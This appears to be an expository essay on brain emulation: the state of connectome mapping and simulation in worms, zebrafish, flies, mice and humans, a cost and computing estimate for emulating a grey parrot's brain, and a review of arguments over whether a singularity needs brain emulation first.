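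A model neuron is a formula that turns inputs into outputs. Even a simple one contains hundreds of adjustable values, such as the strength of each synapse and the time the cell takes to recover after firing. Calculating the formulas for a small brain takes little computing power. Schons estimates that one chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons. Finding the right values is much harder, as the history of worm simulation shows.

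### The worm

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons. White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after a 15-year project in which they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images. Critics of brain emulation often ask why, forty years later, nobody has a working model of such a small animal.

Part of the answer is that the map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), but not how strong each one is. The map also combined data from several animals. Later maps, which Zanichelli and colleagues review, suggest that as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

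The worm is also hard to measure. Most of its neurons probably vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing pulses, so the standard point-neuron model does not describe them. To measure the voltage directly, experimenters have to immobilise a worm, cut it open and study one or a few cells at a time. Filming an intact worm is also difficult because its head moves nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls. One of the larger sets of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 150 neurons in the head, at fewer than two images a second.

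Chemical signals add to the difficulty. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells even where the sender has no synapse with them. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. Some travelled outside the synapses, so even a perfect wiring map would give some wrong predictions.

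OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to model the whole worm, from the ion channels in its cells to its behaviour. The virtual worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the model doesn't respond to what its body encounters. It also doesn't steer by smell or temperature, and it doesn't learn. The team had electrical measurements for only a few ion channels and inferred values for others from related channels in other species.

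BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulates a worm's brain, body and surroundings interacting with one another. The virtual worm zigzags along a chemical gradient as a real one does. But it has only 136 neurons, 45% of a real worm's total, and the researchers checked just five of them against electrical recordings of single cells. They adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled that of real worms. Other strengths might have produced similar activity, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the ones they chose are correct.

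Other researchers try to predict the activity without modelling the mechanism. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict what a worm's neurons would do for up to about 20 seconds. If the error keeps falling with more data as it has so far, they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to predict roughly two minutes. A successful network would be a simulation of the worm's brain activity, but not an emulation.

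This record leaves open whether the worm can be emulated, because nobody has yet collected the necessary data. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. They have not announced how they would pay for it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the slow progress is partly due to a shortage of people. The worm may also be a misleading test case, because most animals rely much more on electrical pulses than it does.

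### The young zebrafish

A zebrafish larva is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons, which makes it the best vertebrate for recording brain activity. For a public data set called ZAPBench, researchers filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one larva about once a second for two hours, while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Earlier work had reached about 80,000 neurons. These recordings miss much of the activity, because the fastest neurons in the fish are about a hundred times faster than the cameras. A newer method, voltage imaging, uses dyes or proteins that respond to a neuron's voltage. It has captured 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at 200 pictures a second, but only in one fish. All these experiments held the fish's head still in a gel, so they show little about how its brain works when it hunts.

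After the ZAPBench recordings, the same team preserved the fish's brain and scanned it with an electron microscope, so researchers could use this fish to test how well wiring predicts activity. Schons expected its connectome to be ready in 2026. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) reported in *A connectomics milestone* that Google had released Fish Fire&Wire, a preliminary data set that combines the activity and structure of a single larva's brain. They still described the fully proofread map of a zebrafish brain as "upcoming".

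The zebrafish map is unfinished, so most models of its brain rely on recordings of neural activity. A team at Google trained a neural network on the ZAPBench films to predict the next frames, but training it first on two other fish did not help. The benchmark is new, so this may only be because nobody has found the right method yet. Vishwanathan and colleagues had more success modelling a small part of the brain from its wiring. Their model covered about 3,000 neurons from one fish's brainstem, including the circuit that holds the eyes steady, and weighted the connections by the number of synapses. It correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position was distributed among the neurons of 20 other fish. A map of one animal can therefore help predict neural activity in others of its species, at least for a simple and well-understood circuit.

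### The fruit fly

The fruit fly, by contrast, has excellent maps but poorer recordings. Its brain contains air-filled tubes that scatter light, and its neurons are very small, so researchers usually study only a few types of cell at a time. But in 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete connectome of a female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. People spent a total of 33 working years proofreading it.

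Shiu and colleagues used the map to build the model that Eon Systems later attached to a virtual body. As Mineault explains, every neuron in the model has the same electrical properties, such as its firing threshold. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, and is made negative if the connection is inhibitory. The team fitted only this constant, choosing it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

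Shiu and colleagues then used the model to predict how other neurons would affect feeding and the cleaning of the antennae, and tested the predictions on real flies. They compared the activity in the model with calcium imaging, and the effects of silencing neurons in the model with the effects of silencing the same neurons in flies. They also switched on individual types of neuron with light to see whether these triggered the behaviour that the model predicted. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. One surprising prediction concerned a little-known group of taste neurons, which turned out to inhibit feeding. In a companion study, Sapkal and colleagues used the model to identify two ways in which a walking fly's brain makes it stop.

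This is the best evidence so far that wiring can predict function, because a model with only one fitted value can't easily be tuned to match the results. However, the tests mainly covered two well-known circuits, and the fitted value came from one of them. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the neurons had any effect. If most had none, a model that always predicted "no effect" would score well too. Unlike real neurons, the model's neurons never fire spontaneously. By September 2025, nobody had built a model of the whole fly brain with its natural level of resting activity.

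Lappalainen and colleagues tested more directly how much the wiring matters. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system and trained the model to detect motion in film clips, adjusting unknown values such as the strength of each type of synapse. The trained model developed many of the responses that experimenters had measured in real flies, including certain cells responding most to movement in one direction. The team also altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses (whether they excite or inhibit) and found that the results depended strongly on having both right.

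In 2026 two groups published maps that extend from the brain into the nerve cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports on one of them, which appeared in *Nature* on 8 June and covers about 160,000 neurons. The researchers found that local circuits, close to the body parts they control, direct many behaviours without a central command, which is a serious problem for any model of the brain alone.

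The other map, of a male fly, appeared in *Cell* on 3 September. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map yet by number of neurons. Scientists had been able to use the data for almost a year, since HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced its release. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* explains that with maps of both sexes, researchers can look for the wiring behind differences in courtship and fighting. Modellers can now connect a simulated brain to a body through the fly's own motor circuits instead of controllers already trained to walk.

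Mineault points out that success with flies may not carry over to larger brains, because learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A fly's brain wiring is much the same from one fly to the next, and it determines much of what the brain does. A model that takes its synaptic strengths from simple counts might therefore work for an animal that inherits most of its skills but fail for one that has to learn them.

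### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of its brain mapped in detail is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain's volume. It contains an estimated 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the images take up more than a thousand terabytes. Before slicing the tissue, the MICrONS consortium had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same animal's visual cortex while it was awake. Software traced all the cells, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

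American laboratories are now trying to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, between 2% and 3% of the whole. One project is using two electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, and has five years to finish. It would need 40 to 50 such microscopes to map a whole mouse brain in the same time.

The cost of mapping brains may be falling faster than the mapping is advancing. According to Schons, a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust put the cost of human proofreading for a whole mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion. If PATHFINDER cut that by a factor of 80, proofreading would cost about $90 million to $260 million. Schons puts the cost of an entire first map in the low hundreds of millions, provided that software does nearly all the proofreading. No one has yet shown that software can do this across a whole mammalian brain, where a single axon may run from one end to the other.

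Detailed models of rodent brains cover only some regions. The Allen Institute has a model of a column of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. About 52,000 of these are modeled in detail, and the rest are point neurons that surround them. Its builders tuned the connections until the neurons fired as they do in recordings. Some of the model's later predictions about wiring were correct, but a subsequent study found that its electrical currents did not match those in real tissue, and the connections had to be adjusted again. The Blue Brain Project built a much larger model of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The project had no connectome, so it placed synapses where computer-generated neurons passed close to one another and then removed most of them to match the density in real tissue. The resulting wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense, as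 the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has objected.

### Supercomputer runs

In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced a model of the entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. A team from the university and the Allen Institute ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how the program models each neuron as a branching tree of many compartments and calculates the ion flow and voltage in each one. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

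That is very fast for such detailed neurons. But the simulation covered only the cortex, which holds about an eighth of a mouse's neurons, and modelled it at rest, without a body or a task. No one has mapped more than a cubic millimetre of the mouse cortex at the level of synapses, so most of the 26 billion connections must be estimates. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He thinks simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain are now technically feasible, but that making them realistic will require much more experimental data.

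The same is true of the largest human model. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI systems). Schons, writing in 2026, still considered it the closest thing to a model of the human brain. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed, so it took about ten hours to run. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which can't show single cells or synapses. To make the model fit on the supercomputer, they also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number.

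The Fudan model has about 50 trillion connections, and nobody has observed any of them in a brain. An emulation has to reproduce the causes of a brain's activity, and in this model those causes are mostly guesses. Doubling the number of neurons or running the model at full speed would not improve the guesses. Shiu's fly model has about 1/600,000 as many neurons but is much closer to an emulation, because its connections come from a real fly and experimenters have tested its predictions.

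### What limits progress

The table gives Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates of how much data a complete set of images would produce at a resolution of ten nanometres. It also gives Schons's rough estimates of the hardware needed to run a model with simple neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Images | Hardware to run a simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 4 to 12 terabytes (whole body) | One chip from the 1980s |
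| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 terabytes | A gaming computer |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | About 20 GPUs |
| Human | 86 billion | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes | About 20,000 GPUs |

Images of a mammal's brain take up a great deal of storage, though compression can shrink them by a factor of up to 128 without harming the tracing of neurons. Running a model of a mouse brain requires relatively modest hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million arithmetic operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The whole brain would need roughly 100 trillion operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's best GPUs in 2025, can do the arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least four to seven of them.

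Dividing a brain among chips also slows the simulation, because neurons on one chip constantly send signals to neurons on others. In the Fudan run, the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for these signals, which was the main reason the model ran so slowly. Estimates of the processing power needed are rough. Schons gives 5,000 to 10,000 trillion operations a second for a mouse brain, 50 to 100 times the figure in the report he co-wrote. But he also concludes that moving data is a tighter limit than calculating.

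Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory and the connections between chips matter more than raw processing power for simulating mammalian brains. They consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental limit. Some of them collect such data or build models from it, so they would benefit if funders agreed. The worm still supports their view, since computers have for about forty years been fast enough to simulate 302 simple neurons.

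Recordings and a wiring map from the same animal are expensive, even for small brains. The zebrafish project has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and has mainly produced data from one fish. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a facility that could routinely record and scan many insect or fish brains. Researchers could use the data to test how much detail an emulation needs.

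## The parrot and crow brain as a target for simulation

Laboratories have so far mapped or modelled the brains of animals that are convenient to study, such as worms, young fish, flies and mice. Sceptics ask for a simulated parrot or crow brain instead because these birds behave flexibly with a brain of only ten or fifteen grams, and so seem to have the smallest brains that are clearly intelligent. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens even did about as well as great apes in its tests.

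### What the birds can do

The most famous of these birds is Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained. He learned to count and acquired more than 100 words, which he combined into phrases and questions, according to American Scientist's *Bird Brain Evolution* (2021). Alex was one bird with years of training, so his record is better evidence of what a grey parrot's brain can learn than of what grey parrots usually do.

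Other experiments test whether parrots can reason by elimination. An experimenter hides food in one of two containers and shows the bird that the other is empty. Many species then pick the container with the food, but critics point out that they may just be avoiding the empty one. *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone* describes a version in which the experimenter shakes the empty container, which makes no noise. The parrot has to work out that silence means no food, and then that the food must be in the other container. Most animals find this difficult, but grey parrots succeeded. Avoidance is a less natural explanation here, because the parrot never sees an empty container.

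Researchers disagree most about whether birds plan. In 2017 Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens to drop a stone into an apparatus, or hand a bottle cap to a person, in return for good food. The ravens also handled other objects that never earned them anything. Later, each raven chose between a useful object and three useless ones. In some tests the choices also included a small piece of food it could eat immediately. A raven that chose the useful object had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours to use it. The ravens chose the useful object far more often than the 20% to 25% expected by chance, and they mostly ignored the small piece of food. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly, as apes do.

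Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that ravens could do all this without imagining the future. His computer model has two kinds of memory. One stores v, the learned value of a particular action in a particular situation, and the other stores w, the learned value of the situation itself. When an action leads from one situation to the next, the model updates both:

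Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v),  Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new situation, w′ is the value it has acquired through learning, and α is the learning rate. A stone, unlike food, has no inborn value. But if the stone repeatedly leads to the apparatus, and the apparatus to food, the food's value spreads back to the apparatus and then to the stone. The raven comes to want the stone for its own sake, as a trained dog comes to like the click that precedes a treat.

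Lind gave the good food a value of 6 and the small piece of food a value of 2. If taking the stone has reached its full value of 6 and the three useless objects are worth nothing, his rule for turning values into choices makes a simulated raven take the stone about 97% of the time. In runs with 500 simulated animals, the model reproduced the main patterns in the raven results, although it did somewhat worse with the stone than the real birds. A simpler version without w failed because it could not learn to value an object that brings no immediate reward.

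Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tried to answer this kind of criticism in a later experiment, *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their team included researchers on both sides of the dispute, and they registered their plan in advance. They started with nine crows and taught them to get meat out of a tube with a stick, work a collapsing platform with a stone, and work a food dispenser with a hook. The crows then learned a routine with the tube, in which they looked at the baited apparatus for a minute, waited five minutes next door, chose one of five objects, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes later.

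Four crows mastered the routine and went on to the test, which alternated between the platform and the dispenser, so the right tool in one trial was the wrong tool in the next. The crows could choose a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. If past reward alone had guided them, they should have taken the stick, which had earned them the most during training. Instead, out of ten trials, one crow got nine right, two got seven and one got three, compared with the two expected from guessing.

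A crow guessing among five objects would have less than a one in a thousand chance of getting seven or more right. The crows may have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, so it is fairer to assume they were choosing among three tools. That raises the probability to about 2%, which is still low, especially since three of the four birds did at least that well.

These results count against the idea that the crows simply took whichever object had the highest value, but a more elaborate form of learning could still explain them. The crows already knew that stones go with the platform, so remembering the platform might make a stone more attractive five minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues concede that they cannot completely rule out associative learning, and they suggest a good further test, in which the crow sees the apparatus and then watches it being removed or destroyed. A crow that was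 planning should then take the apple, while one responding to a remembered association would probably still take the stone.

An emulation of a crow's brain would have to choose the right tool whichever explanation is correct. But if Lind is right about the ravens, a two-line learning rule can imitate some of their most impressive behaviour without modelling a brain. He notes that AI programs have used similar kinds of learning to beat people at chess and Go. Sceptics who want a simulation of the bird's brain therefore can't use these tasks alone to check whether somebody has built one.

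### Neurons and the pallium

Parrot and crow brains contain far more neurons than their size suggests. Before this was discovered, such small brains seemed unlikely to have enough processing capacity for this behaviour. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The researchers broke brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stained the ones from neurons and counted them in small samples.

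The study covered 28 species. MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site, reports that songbirds have between 136 million and 2.17 billion neurons. The raven, whose brain weighs about 14 grams, has the most. A grey parrot has about 1.57 billion neurons, roughly 22 times as many as a mouse and one fifty-fifth as many as a human. Flight probably explains the dense packing, since a heavy brain takes more energy to carry. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the findings, suggests that small, closely packed neurons may also communicate faster.

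The total number of neurons is a crude guide to intelligence, partly because it ignores where they are. Many of the birds' neurons are in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain and the counterpart of the mammalian cortex. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every neuron in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, compared with 0.98 for songbirds and 0.26 for mammals, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. Comparing a parrot with a mammal by total neurons therefore makes the parrot look less well equipped than it is.

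*High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) compared carrion crows, hooded crows and rooks with pigeons, chickens and ostriches. Ostriches have the largest brains of any bird but are not known for being clever. One half of an ostrich's pallium weighs about 7.5 grams and has 200 million neurons, while the same part of a crow or rook weighs about 2 grams and has more than 300 million. The difference was greatest in the mesopallium and nidopallium, which mainly combine information instead of handling raw sensation or movement. There, the crows and rooks had twice as many neurons as the ostriches. A comparison of only six species can't prove that these neurons make crows clever, but it suggests that these two regions would be the most important to include in a simulation.

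The pallium is also organised differently from a mammal's cortex, which is a layered sheet. Most of the pallium consists of dense clusters of neurons, but the *NSF Workshop Report* describes evidence of cortex-like layers and columns in the areas that process sensory information. Similar circuits may have evolved separately in birds and mammals or survived from their last common ancestor, which lived more than 300 million years ago.

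These differences make it risky to fill gaps in a model of a parrot brain with knowledge of mouse neurons. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long fibres connect distant parts of the mammalian cortex, and so would need more neurons to do the same computations. But it also suggests that clusters of neurons may be better than layers for the skills involved in using tools. If either idea is correct, a model that combines a parrot's wiring with mouse-like cells could compute the wrong things.

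AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for signs that either bird or primate brains produce more intelligence per neuron. Its *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) describes a survey in which 83 people read anonymous accounts of how four species behave in the wild. The grey parrot and the owl monkey have similar numbers of neurons, and the other two species, a macaw and a squirrel monkey, have about twice as many. Participants judged the macaw and the squirrel monkey more intelligent overall, mainly because these species use tools in the wild and the other two are not known to. They did not judge either birds or primates to be more intelligent as a group.

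Scott Alexander's blog post *Neurons And Intelligence* takes this as evidence that the different organisation of the two kinds of brain doesn't matter much. The survey is too small to show that, since it included only two birds and two primates. Its participants were not experts, and nobody has checked whether such ratings measure intelligence. It also covered only wild behaviour, so Alex's achievements did not count for the grey parrot. Alexander himself mentions that, by one estimate, pilot whales have 37 billion neurons in the cortex, about twice as many as people, which is awkward for any theory based on counting neurons.

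### An estimate for one grey parrot

Nobody has published a detailed plan for emulating a parrot, but the figures for other animals allow a rough estimate of what it would take. The estimate depends on five assumptions:

1. The parrot has 1.57 billion neurons.
2. Each neuron takes as much computing power and memory to simulate as a mouse neuron. The lower figures are for point neurons and the higher ones for neurons with five compartments.
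3. The parrot's neurons are packed as densely as a raven's, at about 154,000 per milligram. Its brain then weighs about 10 grams and has a volume of about 10 cubic centimetres.
4. The microscope images have a resolution of ten nanometres and take up two bytes for each point.
5. Mapping a neuron costs $100, as in recent work on young zebrafish.

All the per-neuron figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who also describe the American supercomputer El Capitan. One petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second.

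| Requirement | One grey parrot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.5 to 6.3 petaFLOP/s | El Capitan: about 1,740 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 24 to 47 terabytes | El Capitan: more than 5,400 terabytes |
| Image storage | 20 exabytes, or about 160 petabytes after 128-fold compression | A mouse brain: 1 exabyte before compression |
| Mapping | $157 billion | A typical leading supercomputer: $600 million |

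On these assumptions, simulating the parrot's brain would take less than 1% of El Capitan's computing power and memory. About 80 to 165 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips would have enough memory. Communication between the chips might keep the model from running in real time, as it did in the simulation at Fudan University. This would be inconvenient, but the model would still be usable because a virtual world can be slowed down to match the brain.

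The computing estimate could easily be too low. Simulating synapses often takes more computation than simulating neurons, and a parrot's neurons may have more or fewer synapses than a mouse's. Schons's higher estimate for a mouse brain, scaled up to a parrot, gives 110 to 220 petaFLOP/s, which El Capitan could still supply. Even if each neuron had 500 compartments instead of five, and the requirements rose in proportion, the model would just fit on El Capitan, needing about 630 petaFLOP/s and 4,700 terabytes of memory.

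A more serious problem is that these estimates omit long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. *Localized Brain Activation Related to the Strength of Auditory Learning* notes that parrots can learn to imitate new sounds, including human words, throughout their lives. A simulated Alex without long-term plasticity might keep his vocabulary but could not learn new words, so the model would not behave like a typical grey parrot. Adding plasticity would require more computing power and, above all, accurate rules for how a parrot's synapses change.

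The storage figure depends mostly on the brain's volume. Ströckens and colleagues found 100,000 to 200,000 neurons per milligram in the forebrains of the birds they studied, except ostriches. If the density of the parrot's whole brain is in that range, its volume is 8 to 16 cubic centimetres, and the images would take up 16 to 31 exabytes. Several large data centres could probably hold the compressed images.

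Taking the images would be much harder than storing them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty electron microscopes with 91 beams each could image a mouse brain in about four years, if they ran day and night near the top of their practical speed. A parrot's brain is about twenty times as large, so imaging it in the same time would take 400 microscopes. Running one can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At those prices, imaging alone would cost between $14 billion and $70 billion, though buying 400 microscopes would presumably lower the hourly rate.

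The $157 billion estimate for mapping could be too high or too low. Proofreading just the local branches of one large cell in the mouse cortex costs about $400 in wages, or up to $1,000 from a commercial service. At those prices, proofreading a parrot's brain would cost between $630 billion and $1.6 trillion. But if Google's PATHFINDER program cut the $400 by a factor of 80 for every neuron, the total would be about $8 billion. The estimates differ because nobody has tried to map neurons across an entire large brain, and the cost depends mainly on how much of the proofreading can be automated.

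Even with a perfect wiring map, modellers would still lack recordings of the living brain. Recording every neuron in a grey parrot's brain at the rate Schons assumed for mice would take 314 billion readings a second, about 157,000 times as many as million-neuron recordings from mice provide. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recording 100 million neurons as a key challenge for the coming decade. That would cover about 6% of a parrot's neurons, and they warn that physical limits may prevent much further growth. Nobody can estimate the cost of a complete recording because the technology doesn't exist.

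The main obstacle is therefore the lack of biological data. A machine that could run a simple model of a parrot's brain already exists, and buying time on it would be a small part of the cost. But without data on the bird's wiring and the strengths of its synapses, the simulation would resemble the Fudan model.

### What is missing for birds

Nobody has mapped a bird's complete connectome. *Connectomes*, a review from 2023, lists only one bird connectome, a map of the bundles of nerve fibres that link regions of a pigeon's forebrain. The regions form five main groups, and some regions act as hubs. Because the map does not show which neurons connect to which, nobody could use it to build an emulation like the fly model. It also covers only the forebrain, and pigeons do much worse than crows in tests of intelligence.

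Public recordings from birds are scarce too. An analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues quote found about 3.3 million neuron-hours of recordings from single neurons in animals, where one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour. Ten data sets make up more than 94% of the neuron-hours in DANDI, one of the main public archives. They come mostly from zebrafish and mice, with one from macaques. Laboratories that study birds may have more data that modellers can't get, since experts guess that less than 5% of all neural recordings are public.

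Few people working on brain emulation study birds. The 2025 report covers the worm, the zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. Its list of animals that had to be left out includes bees, cockroaches, rats and macaques, but no birds. Neuroscientists do study birds for other reasons, especially to understand how they learn songs. The songbird they study most is the zebra finch, so much of what they know about bird brains concerns a species that stops learning new songs when it grows up, whereas parrots can keep learning new sounds as adults.

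Some bird brains also change more over a year than a single wiring map could capture. In songbirds, a group of neurons that controls singing shrinks between breeding seasons, then gains almost 68,000 new neurons when breeding starts. In birds that store food, the hippocampus, which helps them find it later, changes size with the seasons. Crows are songbirds and many of them store food, so a wiring map of a crow's brain might be accurate for only part of the year. An emulation that ran longer than that would need rules for adding and removing neurons as well as for changing synapses.

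## When simulating an animal brain would have to come first

The difficulty of simulating a parrot's brain affects the timing of a singularity only if somebody has to simulate one first. Nobody seems to have published a full argument that somebody does, so the version below is a reconstruction of what a sceptic would have to claim:

1. There can be no singularity without human-level AI.
2. Nobody can build human-level AI without copying a brain or understanding in detail how one works.
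3. Anyone who copies or understands a human brain must first have done the same for a smaller brain.
4. One of those smaller brains must be a parrot's or a crow's.

If all four premises are true, there will be no singularity until someone can simulate the brain of a parrot or a crow, since anyone who understood a bird's brain in enough detail could presumably simulate it. But each premise is a claim that something is necessary, which is much harder to establish than that it would be useful. If there is a workable way to do without any one of these things, the argument fails.

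The need for human-level AI is the easiest premise to accept, though it may have exceptions. Chalmers points out that a system far below the human level could in principle start the process if it could design a better system, which could design a better one in turn. Human beings are the only clear example he knows of a system that can raise intelligence in this way, and he doesn't think it obvious that anything less intelligent could. Enhancing human brains, discussed below, is another possible exception. Most of the published argument concerns the second premise, that AI requires a brain to copy or understand.

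### Allen and Greaves

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. It came out shortly before that year's Singularity Summit in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. The article disputed Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. Allen and Greaves accepted that one might happen eventually, but thought it was a very long way off.

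Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they considered three ways of getting it: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none was likely to succeed by 2045.

They argued that scientists had only begun to understand human cognition, and that understanding it fully by 2045 would require a massive acceleration. Neuroscience advances irregularly, through occasional discoveries such as neuroplasticity, and they saw no sign of exponential progress. They also expected it to be slowed by what they called the complexity brake: as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage in The Dish's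 *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that understanding the structure of the human brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because a closer look keeps revealing more variation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) similarly explains that neurons share a basic way of signalling, but that practically every other feature varies between types of neuron and even between individual cells.

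Duplicating a brain would run into the same problem, because even with a good scan, modellers would need to know how the parts behave. Allen and Greaves thought AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch, was not improving exponentially, and would also be slowed by the complexity brake.

Their case therefore supports the sceptics about birds less than it first appears to. Allen and Greaves did not rule out building AI without copying or understanding a brain, but they expected it to be slow. In one sentence of the article, which *Existential risk from AI* reproduces with other passages, they do go further and claim that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". But inventors have often made things work before anyone could explain them, and the outline of the article contains no argument that software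 for thinking must be different.

Their forecasts are also hard to check. AI Impacts objects that the article offers no comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Knowing that progress is slow and the goal is far off doesn't tell us whether researchers will reach it by a particular year. Other people with at least as much expertise also disagreed.

### Replies from Kurzweil and Cannon

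The following week, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the book whose title Allen had borrowed, because he cited only an essay from 2001. The complaint may be fair, but it is irrelevant to whether the brain is too complicated to understand in time.

Kurzweil had a more substantial argument based on the genome, which Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes and disputes. He reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it looks.

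The genome's fifty million bytes are 400 million bits, and a human brain has a few hundred trillion synapses, so the genome can supply only about one bit for every million synapses. It must contain rules for growing a brain, and chance and experience must determine most of the details. Copying an adult brain requires measuring those details, and the genome's small size doesn't make that any easier. To grow a simulated brain from the rules instead, someone would have to work out how an embryo carries them out.

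But the argument does suggest that a fairly short recipe for a learning system, followed by years of experience, can be enough for human intelligence. That is encouraging for people who want to build AI directly, since there is no known reason that the genome's recipe must be the only one that works.

In an early piece for the website Edge, Kurzweil had predicted that in fifteen or twenty years computers would use biologically inspired models, which people would devise "largely by understanding how the brain works". So he and Allen agreed more than the tone of their exchange implies. Both regarded brain science as a main route to AI, but they disagreed about how fast it could progress.

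In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the writer Lincoln Cannon rejected this shared assumption, arguing that people can scan, model and run a system without understanding it. He said scanners were improving exponentially, and if this continued, people would be able to simulate human brains this century, unless experts had underestimated the brain's complexity by many orders of magnitude.

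A modeller can copy a brain without a theory of thought, as Cannon rightly says, but still needs the local rules by which the brain's parts change. Allen and Greaves were asking for those rules when they objected that a scan is not enough. The worm *C. elegans* supports their objection so far, because researchers have had its wiring map for forty years without producing a working copy. Cannon answered that scanners would come to capture activity as well as structure, and gave functional MRI as an example. But MRI can't show single cells, and the methods that can are far from covering a whole mouse brain.

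Understanding a brain in the fuller sense is harder than copying one. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, an online essay, quotes the book *The Idea of the Brain* on the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons in crustaceans. Scientists have mapped its connectome, yet Eve Marder's group still can't fully explain how even some small parts of it work. In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston asked in an article whether circuits of this type could be understood at all, and the picture has only become more complicated since.

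This is an example of the complexity brake in a circuit a tenth the size of the worm's nervous system. If human-level AI required this kind of understanding of a human brain, nobody alive today should expect to see it. But as the essay's title suggests, engineers may be able to build an AI roughly modeled on the brain long before anyone can explain the brain.

### The claim that no machine can match a brain

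Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith defend a stronger version of the second premise in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, and that this is impossible. Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) sets out their reasoning in steps and criticises each one.

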